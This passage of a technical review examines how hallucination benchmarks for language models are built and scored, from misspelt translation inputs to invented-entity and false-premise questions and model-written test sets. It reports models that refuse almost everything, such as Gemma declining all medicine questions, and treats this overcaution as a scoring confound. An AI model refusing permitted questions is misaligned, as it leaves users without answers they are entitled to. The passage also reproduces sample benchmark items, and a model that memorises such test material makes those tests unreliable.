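| M2M-100 (1.2B) | 0.083% | 12.53% | 0.035% | 0.110% | 0% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100 (12B) | 0.296% | 11.22% | 0.017% | 0.034% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% | – | 0.183% | – | 0% | – |

The first two columns measure different things. The natural rate is the probability that the model hallucinates on an original sentence. The altered rate is the probability that it hallucinates after the change, given that it translated the original well. The first rule removes every sentence that caused a natural hallucination before any are altered, so a lower altered rate doesn't mean that misspelling a sentence makes a model hallucinate less.

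Suppose a model hallucinates on 10% of ordinary sentences, whether or not they are misspelt, and misspelling makes it hallucinate on 0.3% of the rest. A user who misspells things would see a rate of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.003, or about 10.3%. The altered test would give a rate of 0.3%, because it includes only sentences the model handled correctly before they were misspelt.

The natural test also includes Azerbaijani, Pashto and Tamil, which the altered test does not. Guerreiro and colleagues left Tamil out of the altered test because they couldn't find enough sentences that the models translated adequately. A few very bad translation directions also raise the natural averages. For the smallest M2M-100 model, the average for languages with little data is 15.20%, but the median is 2.86%. For languages with a medium amount of data, where bad translations are much rarer, the natural rates are only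 about two to six times the altered ones.

The detectors are probably a smaller problem. To find natural hallucinations, Guerreiro and colleagues looked for translations that drew very little on the source sentence or repeated a phrase too often. These detectors would also have caught more than 85% of the hallucinations in the altered test. Most of the rest were serious mistranslations not clearly detached from the source, such as text in the wrong language. The first detector's general reliability is less clear, because Xu and colleagues measured the source's contribution differently and found it slightly higher in hallucinations than in good translations.

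Guerreiro and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the original translation has little effect on whether a sentence fails after a change, because the correlation between the two is at most 0.05 in size. I don't think that follows, because correlations with very rare events are almost always small.

The smallest M2M-100 model's rates imply about 54 hallucinations in roughly 37,000 altered sentences. With so few, a correlation of −0.05 would mean that the sentences that led to hallucinations had originally scored about 1.3 standard deviations below the rest, a large difference.

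The ChatGPT figures need the most caution. The published rates are consistent with about 1,200 altered sentences per language, so 0.059% is about five hallucinations across seven languages, and 0.183% is about 42 across nineteen. For the languages with the most data, ChatGPT produced no hallucinations in about 6,000 sentences, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.05%. Some failures were also odd. Given "it Luxembourg has a long history but its independence dates from 1839", ChatGPT replied in Vietnamese that the sentence was in English and so could not be translated into Vietnamese.

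The vast majority of ChatGPT's hallucinations disappeared when Guerreiro and colleagues sampled from it again. This undermines the paired design, because a failure on an altered sentence may be due to chance and not the alteration. Suppose ChatGPT failed on one translation in 600 regardless of spelling. The first rule would keep only sentences that ChatGPT translated well the first time, the altered versions would be sampled separately, and the test would give a rate of 0.17% even though the changes had no effect. Translating the unaltered sentences a second time would reveal this. The other models don't have this problem, because they searched for a likely translation instead of drawing one at random.

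### Answers that change while accuracy does not

The translation tests count good translations that a change makes bad, but not bad ones that it improves. In question answering, newly wrong and newly correct answers can almost cancel out, so different versions of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls this prompt multiplicity. An earlier version of the paper appeared at an ICLR workshop in 2025.

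One study tested 16 open models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, it shuffled the answer options. Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between versions, yet its choice changed at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but changed its choice on only 31.0%.

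Stable accuracy does not establish that a model is stable, because its individual answers can still change. A model that guessed at random on 5,000 four-option questions would score about 25% each time, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, even though most of its answers would change between runs.

In the 2026 paper, the measure behind the headline figure of over 50% counts any change of option, including from one wrong answer to another. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*, an ICLR 2025 abstract, instead describes the figure as the share of responses that switch between correct and incorrect. The measure also rises with the number of versions tested, because a single disagreement is enough. If a model picks one option 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, two versions disagree in about 10% of cases, but ten versions include at least one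 disagreement in about 40%.

Ganesh and colleagues also calculate how often a model gives the same answer to two randomly chosen versions of a question, and treat the question as stable if the answers agree at least 80% of the time. This separates stable errors from unstable ones, which look the same in a single test. In one Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, Llama3-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, while Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again in a different way could expose only the first error. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were stable.

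Of the three main question sets, only Wiki-FACTOR, which is based on Wikipedia, involved paraphrase. A small language model reworded the prompts, and every large model that Ganesh and colleagues list changed its choice on at least 37% of questions. They did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of the changes may have been justified. The researchers calculated which option each model assigned the highest probability instead of having it write an answer, so the models could not abstain, and the results may not apply to written responses.

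Paraphrase can also affect retrieval. When Ganesh and colleagues added a search step that fetched Wikipedia passages, overall accuracy improved, but different wordings of a question often fetched different passages. The models' answers to many questions they had consistently got wrong then varied with the wording.

### Translation by newer language models

No published study seems to have repeated the count by Guerreiro and colleagues with language models from 2025 or 2026. The newer work mostly measures output quality or gives examples.

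*Lius* (2026), which adapts a language model to translate Indonesian into Kupang Malay, is one of the few to mention hallucination. The model handled misspellings well. For example, it correctly translated "emudian", a misspelling of the Indonesian word for "then", as "abis itu". When the researchers deleted whole words, the translations became inaccurate and included invented content. But deletion, unlike misspelling, removes information, so, as with shuffled text, the original is no longer a fair standard for the judge.

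With a chat model, a tester can also alter the instruction and leave the text unchanged. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) adds errors to the translation request but not to the source sentence. The correct translation is therefore the same in both versions, which avoids the problem that deletion creates. However, the comparison applies to users who write careless requests about clean text, not to those whose text contains errors.

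Using typos that people have actually made makes the errors more realistic. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected more than 40,000 typos from Wikipedia and inserted them into test inputs in six languages. Every model did worse, though the paper measured task performance, not hallucination. The researchers also chose how many typos to insert, using a ratio of 0.2 throughout. To estimate the effect on users, a tester would also need to know how often typos occur in users' messages.

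## Ordinary questions about things that do not exist

A tester can also keep the wording of a question ordinary and invent the thing it asks about. "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" is a question that anyone might type, but there is no such brand. The generator behind it has two parts: a stock of natural-looking sentences with a gap in them, and a supply of invented names to fill the gap. If $T$ is the distribution of sentences, $N$ the distribution of names, and $a(t,e)$ the probability that the model treats the invented thing $e$ as real when sentence $t$ asks about it, the test measures

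$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim N}\big[a(t,e)\big].$$

The main advantage is that grading is simple. Any specific description of the printer is false, so the judge only has to decide whether the response gives one. Nobody has to look up facts or write reference answers, and a program can generate any number of new questions.

The drawback is that the test measures only how often a model fails to abstain when there is nothing to know, not how accurate it is on real facts. A model that replied "I don't know" to every message would score 0%, the best possible score.

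### Recombined and brainstormed names

Bang and colleagues made names in two different ways for NonExistentRefusal, the part of their test that deals with invented things.

To build the MixedEntities set, a program swapped words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked that the results were not in the source lists. The species names came from a database with more than 145,000 entries, and the medicine names from a list of 250,000 products. The program made 2,000 names of each kind, including the animal name *Penapis lusitanica*.

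For GeneratedEntities, language models generated names of businesses, events and products. Each request specified a type, such as a café or a natural disaster, and usually a city or country. Models' results varied depending on which model had generated the names, so Bang and colleagues had two models propose names and a third combine them, rotating three models through these roles. They then searched the web to check that the names did not exist. This produced 1,950 names.

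Both sets used the same ten wordings, such as "I'm curious about the {type} {name}. What can you tell me?" Llama-3.1-70B classified each response by whether it treated the thing as real, and people agreed with the classification for 94.77% of 440 responses. The table gives the false acceptance rate, which is the share of responses that treated the thing as real, for nine of the 13 models. The medicines and bacteria columns are parts of MixedEntities.

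| Model | MixedEntities | Medicines only | Bacteria only | GeneratedEntities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.5% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 4.3% | 35.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.1% | 21.0% | 80.6% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.7% | 0% | 87.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 10.8% | 93.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 21.8% | 91.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.9% | 41.8% | 83.8% | 14.8% |
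| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1% | 27.6% | 96.6% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 90.3% | 96.7% | 78.0% |

Every model accepted the recombined names more often than the brainstormed ones, although one passage in the paper states the opposite. The three best models and the two worst are the same on both sets, but the order in between changes a lot. Claude 3 Haiku is 11th of 13 on MixedEntities and 4th on GeneratedEntities, while Gemma-2-9B goes from 5th to 10th. Sixteen of the 78 pairs of models are in the opposite order on the two sets.

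The data don't establish that recombined names fool models better than brainstormed ones, because the two sets have no subject in common. The recombined names are for species and medicines, and the brainstormed ones are for businesses, events and products, so a difference in results could come from the subject or from how the names were made.

The differences within MixedEntities suggest that a model's acceptance rate depends heavily on the kind of thing named. GPT-4o accepted 91% of the bacteria but only 22% of the medicines, although the program made both sets of names by recombining words. Its rate for medicines is close to its 19% for brainstormed names, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B accepted recombined medicines less often than brainstormed names. To separate the effect of the kind of thing from the effect of how the names were made, a tester would need to have models brainstorm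 species names and a program recombine the words of real business names.

Species names may be especially hard because a recombined name usually contains a real genus (the first word) and a real second word, so only the pairing is false. A Claude model described the invented *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant of the genus *Koponeniella*, native to Mexico, and added that this was all it could say with confidence. The question had already called it a plant and the name includes the genus, so the model added little beyond the claim about Mexico. The grading rule still counts the response as an acceptance, as it would a much longer invented description.

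Models most often accepted invented businesses and events when these were set in places that books mention moderately often. Bang and colleagues suggest that models have enough information about famous places to identify an invention, and can detect how little they have about obscure ones.

The lowest rates in the table depend heavily on the judge. Llama-3.1-405B scored 2.3% on GeneratedEntities, but it would have scored about 5% or more if the judge had mistaken 5% of its refusals for acceptances. The judge must therefore have made this mistake less often with that model than the overall disagreement of about 5% suggests. It may still have missed some acceptances, in which case the true rate is higher.

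### Questions that are easy to guess

Some questions about the same invented subject are easier to answer with a guess than others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a test called SyntHal, which covers 15 relations, such as a landmark and its country or a company and its chief executive, with 200 invented subjects for each. When asked what country Tedoso Hall is in, one model answered the United States. Another response named a "Golan Vekstein" as the person who runs Dalete Systems.

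The judge had to label each response as either a hallucination or a refusal. A hedged guess counted as a hallucination and an off-topic reply as a refusal. The hallucination rate is the share of all responses labeled as hallucinations.

Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether the rate depends on how linear the relation is inside the model. A model represents the Eiffel Tower and France as two long lists of numbers. Suppose that one fixed calculation, the same for every landmark, turns a landmark's list into something close to its country's list. The relation between landmarks and countries is then linear. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the subject's list, the calculation is

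$$\hat{\mathbf{o}}=W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b},$$

where the matrix $W$ and the shift $\mathbf{b}$ belong to the relation and do not change from one subject to the next. The researchers fitted both on three quarters of a set of real pairs and tested them on the rest. Their linearity score is the average increase in cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction, between the subject's list and the right answer's list once the calculation has been applied to the subject. In their examples, landmarks and countries score 0.94, and companies and chief executives 0.62.

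They hypothesize that a linear relation makes guessing easy. The calculation works on any subject, so it produces something like a country even for a hall that doesn't exist, and the model may treat the result as a known fact. When the relation isn't linear, a model with no information about a company has no such easy way to produce a chief executive's name and is more likely to respond that it doesn't know.

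In all four models, hallucination rates were higher for more linear relations. Lu and colleagues first used a system prompt that told the model to answer with a single short phrase. They then repeated the test without that prompt, and again with one that told the model to answer only if it knew and otherwise say "I don't know."

| Model | Correlation with linearity | Rate: short phrase | Rate: no system prompt | Rate: told to admit ignorance |
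|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

The correlations come from the short-phrase version. Each is based on only 15 relations, so they are imprecise, and Gemma's 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.95. Without a system prompt, the pattern remained in three models, but Llama hallucinated too rarely for a test.

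A simpler explanation is that answers are easier to guess when there are few possibilities, as with the seven continents, than when there are many, as with the name of a person's father. Lu and colleagues checked this by measuring how varied the right answers are for real subjects. Linearity usually still helped to predict the hallucination rate, but it helped much less once they accounted for the effective number of answers, a count that gives rare answers less weight. Adding linearity then raised the adjusted R² (roughly the share of variation explained) only from 0.61 to 0.65, an improvement that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The results are therefore nearly as consistent with easy guessing in general as with the proposed mechanism, which the researchers describe as untested.

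The system prompt has a much larger and less ambiguous effect. Qwen's rate fell from 87% to 27% to zero on the same 3,000 questions. Qwen was the worst model when told to reply in a single short phrase, but Gemma was the worst without that instruction. A short phrase leaves little room to explain that a subject is unfamiliar, so the 87% partly reflects the answer format. The wording of the question had a similar effect in *PhantomBench*.

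SyntHal also gives a reason not to use hallucination rates on invented entities to predict accuracy on real facts. Models hallucinated most about invented subjects when the questions involved linear relations, but when Lu and colleagues asked about real subjects, the answers models gave were more accurate for those relations.

### Real names in false claims

A question can also mention only real things and still assume something false. For one of the nine tasks in *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) used a list of 400 notable people to make 1,500 pairs whose lives did not overlap. They asked models to describe the famous meeting between the two people in each pair, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Watt died in 1819 and Nietzsche was born in 1844, so any account of the meeting is false.

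This recombines real names much as MixedEntities does, but the check is stronger than looking for a name in a database, since a missing name may still belong to something real. Two people who were never alive at the same time cannot have met.

Another task asks for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v", when there are none. Unlike the question about the meeting, this prompt tells the model to write "no response" if it cannot answer. The task also tests spelling, and because models read tokens instead of letters, one that lists a continent may have misjudged the spelling rather than failed to notice that the request was impossible. The grading rule is strict and counts any failure to abstain as a hallucination. If someone asked for five items when only three exist, the most helpful response would be to list the three and explain that there are no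 more, but this rule would seem to count that as a hallucination.

A further 1,780 prompts ask for scientific references that support a claim, such as the claim that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. The claims come from sources including a biological database, a set of common misconceptions and a collection of false beliefs about COVID-19. A program checks whether each cited title appears in Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers. A model can therefore pass by citing real papers that don't support the claim. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to later work.

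The best of the 14 models responded 29% of the time across the tasks where models should have abstained. All 14, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, dated from 2024 or earlier. The judge for the impossible meetings agreed with human labels in 83% of the cases checked, making it less reliable than the one Bang and colleagues used.

If a model describes a meeting between Nietzsche and Watt, it may lack information about when they lived, or it may have that information and accept the false premise anyway. To separate these explanations, Xu and Ma (2024), in *DecoPrompt*, selected 100 books whose authors the model being tested could name. They then told the model that a celebrity had written one of the books and asked for more information. Llama-2-13B could name Jack Finney as the author of *Time and Again*, but when told that the actress Monica Barbaro had written it, the model agreed and made up a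 plot.

Xu and Ma's other set paired made-up people with made-up achievements, such as Alexander Whitley's invention of the "ZeroGravity Boot". They kept only achievements that the model had rejected when asked about them directly. They then worded each of the 100 pairs in ten ways. Llama-2-7B still accepted the false claim in 7.3% of cases, Llama-2-13B in 14.7%, Vicuna-13B in 38.1% and Vicuna-7B in 68.0%.

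This design is more informative than asking about an unknown name, because it shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. But the questions depend on what each model knew, so the four rates don't come from exactly the same generator. The rates for the book questions are also uncertain, because the paper has two tables with the same caption and different numbers. Llama-2-7B's rate is 53.7% in one and 33.3% in the other.

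Xu and Ma then asked whether they could predict which wordings would cause hallucinations. They used the model's average surprise at the prompt, which they call its entropy:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. Prompts with higher entropy led to more hallucinations in every model, although a heading in the paper has this reversed. When the researchers used the lowest-entropy wording for each invented person, Vicuna-13B's hallucination rate fell from 38.1% to 10.0%. The reductions were much smaller for the book questions.

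The entropy of a sentence depends on its wording, so it isn't clear whether entropy or wording matters. Perhaps Vicuna-13B did well on one or two of the ten wordings, and those happened to have low entropy. Rates for each wording would help to settle this, but Xu and Ma do not report them. Choosing wordings by another model's entropy reduced Vicuna-13B's rate only to between 36% and 38%, so whatever helped was specific to Vicuna-13B.

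The pattern does not extend to random tokens. A model would assign them a far lower probability than any of these sentences, but according to Cherepanova and Zou, chat models typically respond that such input makes no sense. Unlike random tokens, a false claim in fluent English contains a statement the model can agree with.

### Requests that join unrelated ideas

*Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sato, 2025) used a looser kind of false premise. The main prompt asked for help with a scientific prediction method that fuses the periodic table with tarot cards. One of the two control prompts asked only how those subjects compare. The other combined two subjects that go together more sensibly, aperiodic tilings (patterns that never repeat) and traditional crafts. All three prompts were about 30 tokens long. OpenAI's o3 model scored the responses from 0 (factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or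 speculation).

The fused prompt scored higher than the comparison prompt, and the prompt about crafts scored lowest. This is some evidence that mentioning two distant subjects isn't enough to cause the problem. The six models' typical scores for the fused prompt ranged from 2 or 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose output described such a method as unscientific, to 9 for DeepSeek-R1.

Sato's experiment is weak evidence about hallucination. Each condition had only one prompt, so any difference might come from the particular request. The main prompt asks the model to build something, while the comparison prompt asks it to analyse something, which invites less speculation whatever the subject. Sato analysed 15 scores per model for the fused prompt, but these came from only three responses, which o3 scored five times each. Repeated scoring measures how consistent the judge is, not how much the model's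 responses vary, so the significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

No human checked the scores, which also penalise speculation that the user asked for. GPT-4o suggested matching hydrogen with the Fool, a tarot card that stands for beginnings. The judge gave the response 7 out of 10 while noting that "no concrete chemical facts are misstated". A person who asked for a tarot deck based on chemistry might consider that a good answer. A single score for hallucination and speculation can't distinguish playing along with an idea from claiming that it works.

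### False premises that people really hold

Testers can also collect questions with false premises instead of writing them. FalseQA consists of questions that people wrote specifically to contain a false premise, while CREPE consists of questions that people asked on Reddit, with labels for those that rest on one. The builder of a constructed set decides how many questions contain a false premise, so testers can use the set to measure how a model handles such questions but not how often users ask them. A collection of real questions can help measure both, at least for the forum it came from.

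False premises in natural questions are also likely to be more plausible than those in random prompts, because someone who sincerely asks a question believes its premise. Few people believe that Nietzsche met Watt, but many believe a common myth or remember the wrong author for a book. A model may be less likely to detect a believable mistake, and a common one may also appear in its training data.

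Real questions are harder to label because someone has to find out whether the premise is false, and a false premise may later become true. Xu and Ma give the example of a question about Donald Trump's first tweet after Elon Musk restored his account. They say the premise is false because Trump had not tweeted since. But he had tweeted his police photograph in August 2023, the year before their paper, so a model that described this tweet would have been right.

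### Accidental real names and obvious fakes

A similar problem is that some invented names turn out to be real. Lu and colleagues searched Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database of facts about people and things, for all 3,000 of their subjects and flagged only five, too few to affect the overall rate much. All five were superheroes, and two, Captain Lake and Captain Lara, were clear matches.

This search would miss anyone who isn't famous, though. One of the example questions asks for the father of Emily Brown, a name that many real people must share. Refusing is still the right response, but only because the name could refer to any of them.

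Web searches cover more, but they can miss a small shop, and a name that is unused today may belong to a new business next year. The Hong Kong bookstore Storyhouse is invented, but Chester, England, has a real Storyhouse, an arts centre with a library. A reply that mentioned the one in Chester and included a question about whether the user had the wrong city would be helpful, and a judge should not count it as a hallucination about Hong Kong.

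The opposite problem is a name so odd that it reveals the test. Names such as Busu Bobaka and Bolo-03459 might do this, while the mistakes of real users would not. Bang and colleagues found that models often identified names they had generated themselves as nonexistent. A low hallucination rate on such names may therefore show only that the model can detect invented names.

Lu and colleagues looked into this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how realistic each subject's name seemed, from 1 to 5. The averages for the 15 relations ranged from 3.3 to almost 5. Controlling for these ratings hardly changed the link between linearity and hallucination. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was not one of the tested models, so its ratings may not reflect which names those models treated as suspicious.

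Making invented names more realistic makes them more convincing but also more likely to belong to someone. Recombined species names are a reasonable compromise because their parts are real and the number of possible pairings is huge. However, the check covers only the species in the database, and biologists have named well over a million, so a name that passes could still be real.

### Models that refuse too much

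A model can also get a low false acceptance rate by refusing almost everything. Gemma-2-9B's 0% on invented medicines is an extreme case, because Gemma models declined to give information about any medicine, real or invented. Bang and colleagues assigned the 0% after checking some of the responses. Without medicines, Gemma-2-9B's average on MixedEntities rises from 58.7% to 78.3%, and its rank falls from 5th to 8th.

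Llama-3.1-8B had the second-lowest false acceptance rate on both sets of invented names, far below GPT-4o's. But it refused 83% of Bang and colleagues' separate questions about real facts from Wikipedia. In the table below, the last column is the first minus the second.

| Model | Attempted real questions | Accepted invented things (average of both sets) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 13% | 4 points |
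| Llama-3.1-405B | 43% | 7% | 36 points |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 42% | 54 points |

Llama-3.1-8B was barely more willing to answer questions about real things than about invented ones, so its low rate of accepting invented things is poor evidence that it can tell the two apart. GPT-4o accepted far more invented things, but by this measure it also distinguished them from real ones much better. The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia questions ask for precise facts on other subjects, and a model that answers them may still be wrong.

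Instructions can cause the same confusion. Telling models to admit ignorance almost eliminated hallucinations in SyntHal, but Lu and colleagues tested this instruction only on invented subjects. It might also stop models from answering questions they could get right. Xu and Ma cite earlier work in which adding an explicit check for false premises made models worse at answering valid questions.

The remedy is to mix real subjects of the same kind into the test. For every invented medicine, a tester would ask about a real one in the same words and under the same system prompt, then report how often the model answers each kind of question. Gemma would answer neither kind, so readers would not mistake its failure to answer for knowledge of which medicines exist.

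## Questions written by language models

Tests that ask about invented things mostly use a few fixed sentences with a gap for the name. A language model can instead write the whole question, which makes the wording more varied and removes the need for human writers. The table compares three ways to do this.

| | Writing from a document | Writing from an instruction | Using a model's own samples |
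|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Tester chooses the documents | Tester names a topic, model picks the subjects | Model picks everything |
| Answerable? | Tester can check against the document | Unknown without research | Unknown, and it may not be a question |
| Reference answer | Comes from the document | None, unless someone finds one | None |
| Freshness | New wording each time, and new facts if the documents are new | New wording, old facts | New wording, old facts |
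| Left to the writing model | Which facts to ask about, and how | Also the subjects and their difficulty | Also the kinds of request |

If $D$ is the distribution of documents and $W$ is the writing model, the first method has the generator

$$G(x)=\sum_d D(d)\,W(x\mid d).$$

The tester controls $D$. The second method has no $D$, so the writer's habits determine everything that the instruction leaves open.

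The best-known early test of the second kind is LongFact, from *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 wrote prompts on 38 topics, such as "What can you tell me about the Ghost Orchid?" The prompts came with no document to check responses against, so a program split each response into individual facts and searched Google for evidence. Bang and colleagues point out that search results change, which makes it hard to compare models tested at different times.

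In the third method, a tester gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a message that a user might have sent. *Magpie* (2024) used this method to make training data. The method suits hallucination tests less well, especially if the model under test also writes the prompts, because that model will tend to write questions about things that are common in its own training data.

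### PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki

PreciseWikiQA is the part of *HalluLens* that asks short factual questions. Bang and colleagues generate it as follows:

1. Take 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages, collected in September 2023.
2. Sort them into ten difficulty levels by harmonic centrality, which is higher for pages that other pages can reach in few links. This is a stand-in for how often the subject appears in training data. World War II is an easy subject, and *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from Madagascar, is a hard one.
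3. Draw 500 pages from each level and one random section from each page.
4. Have Llama-3.1-70B write a question about the section that has a single short answer and needs no other context.
5. Give the model the question and the section, and have it answer or reply "unanswerable". If the question is unanswerable, write another. Discard questions with answers longer than ten words.

The process produces 5,000 questions, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?", and runs again for each new test set, so a model can't have memorised the questions, although it has probably trained on the source pages.

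LongWiki's prompts require answers of at least a paragraph, for example about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. All 250 prompts come from the five easier levels, because models would refuse too many of the harder ones. A prompt is dropped if Llama-3.1-70B's trial answer to it has fewer than four sentences.

To grade a response, Llama-3.1-405B splits it into claims and compares each with the five most relevant passages from a Wikipedia search. If the passages support $s$ of the $c$ claims, precision is $s/c$. Because a model could get high precision by writing one safe sentence, the test also measures recall, which is $s/32$ up to a maximum of 1. A response with 24 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%.

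The table shows results for nine of the 13 models. The last column is 100% minus precision.

| Model | PreciseWikiQA: refused | Wrong, of attempted | Correct, of all | LongWiki: unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 30.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 54.6% |
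| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 51.3% | 17.7% | 34.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 43.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 24.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 85.2% | 12.7% | 55.5% |

Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate on the short questions it attempted, but it attempted fewer than half. It answered 12% of all questions wrongly, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, which also got far more right. When the pages were obscure, Llama refused more often and its error rate on the questions it attempted stayed about the same, while GPT-4o kept answering and made more errors. A tester who looked only at Llama's error rate might therefore conclude that the difficulty levels don't work.

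Three newly generated sets gave similar results. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over the models, was 0.56 percentage points for correct answers and 1.01 for errors among attempted answers. Sampling 5,000 independent questions would alone produce standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.9, so regenerating the questions adds little or no noise. Their agreement is good evidence that the set is large enough, but it doesn't rule out bias in the writing model, because the same model wrote all three sets and would repeat any bias.

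The LongWiki percentages are much less certain. People who checked 500 claims agreed with the automatic verdict only 76.8% of the time. The search missed relevant evidence for 15.4% of claims, and about 5% could not be verified in Wikipedia. The test counts unverifiable claims as hallucinations, so it wrongly includes some true ones. GPT-4o's 29% is therefore a rough estimate, but its lead over Mistral Nemo is probably too large to be the result of grading errors.

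### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues' test of specialist knowledge, also uses a model to write questions from documents, but the documents are academic and industry sources. The original set, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention 0, and the total is scaled to between −100 and 100. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a confidence threshold of 0.5, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. PreciseWikiQA has no such penalty for wrong answers and counts every refusal as a failure, on the assumption that the model has seen the page.

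At launch, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 on the revised version of October 2026, a large improvement, though scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable. It would have scored about 57 if it had abstained on half of the questions it got wrong.

### Repetitive questions

When a writer has only an instruction to go on, it may keep asking about the same few subjects. Repetition makes a test less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 questions fall into 50 groups of 20 near-duplicates, and a model's errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of independent questions is

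$$\frac{1000}{1+(20-1)\times 0.5}\approx 95,$$

and the standard error of a 50% hallucination rate rises from 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points.

Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, measured how narrow models' choices are. They sent four models 100 requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", repeating each request 100 times. For a typical request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 1,000 names in total but only 16 different ones, compared with the 10 it would have given by repeating the same list every time.

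They then put an unrelated random word in front of each request. The table gives the number of different answers and the effective number, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits. The effective number gives less weight to rare answers. It is calculated here from their published entropies.

| Model | Different answers: plain | With random word | Effective number: plain | With random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
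| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 | 14.4 | 17.9 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 15.2 | 16.9 |

All the gains are statistically significant, but Agrawal and Goyal call them relatively small. Gemma gave almost twice as many different answers, but most of the new ones must have been rare, because the effective number of answers rose by only a quarter. Using ten random words instead of one made no clear difference. With Gemma, meaningless strings such as "askfjiwubrc" reportedly worked as well as words, but the figures for strings and words are identical in all four cases, which may be a copying error.

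More variety isn't always an improvement. A second version of the requests included some with only one right answer, such as the ten largest African countries by area. Any extra variety in those answers must come from errors. The researchers didn't notice worse answers, but they measured only variety. If a random word pushes a model writing questions towards obscure subjects, the model might likewise start inventing facts to ask about.

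The study tested lists, not question writing, so it is only indirect evidence that seeds would help. A random document is probably a better seed than a random word, because it restricts the writer to a particular subject and supplies the facts. PreciseWikiQA does this with 5,000 pages. Its questions may still be similar in form, since one model writes all of them to the same specification.

### Easier questions than people write

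The most direct comparison is *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025). It used language models to write new versions of two reading tests written by people, CondaQA, about negation, and DROP, about quantities. The new questions often followed the original guidelines and cost far less, but they were easier for models. Both tests supply the passage with the question, so the result may not apply to questions that models must answer from memory.

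The only comparison for questions written by language models is a rough one. GPT-4o answered 53% of PreciseWikiQA correctly but less than 40% of SimpleQA. OpenAI hired people to write the SimpleQA questions, although Bang and colleagues describe them as model-written. OpenAI also required most of the questions to make one of its own models hallucinate, so the lower score may reflect that selection more than the writers' skill.

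Testers can filter model-written questions for difficulty in the same way, but this changes the meaning of the error rate. If a filter keeps question $x$ with probability $k(x)$, the new generator is proportional to $G(x)k(x)$. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. If the filter keeps only the questions that the first model got wrong, that model's error rate becomes 100%, while the other's stays at 20%. Bang and colleagues similarly argue that HaluEval 2.0 may overstate how common hallucination is, because its makers selected its 8,770 questions as ones on which models were likely to hallucinate.

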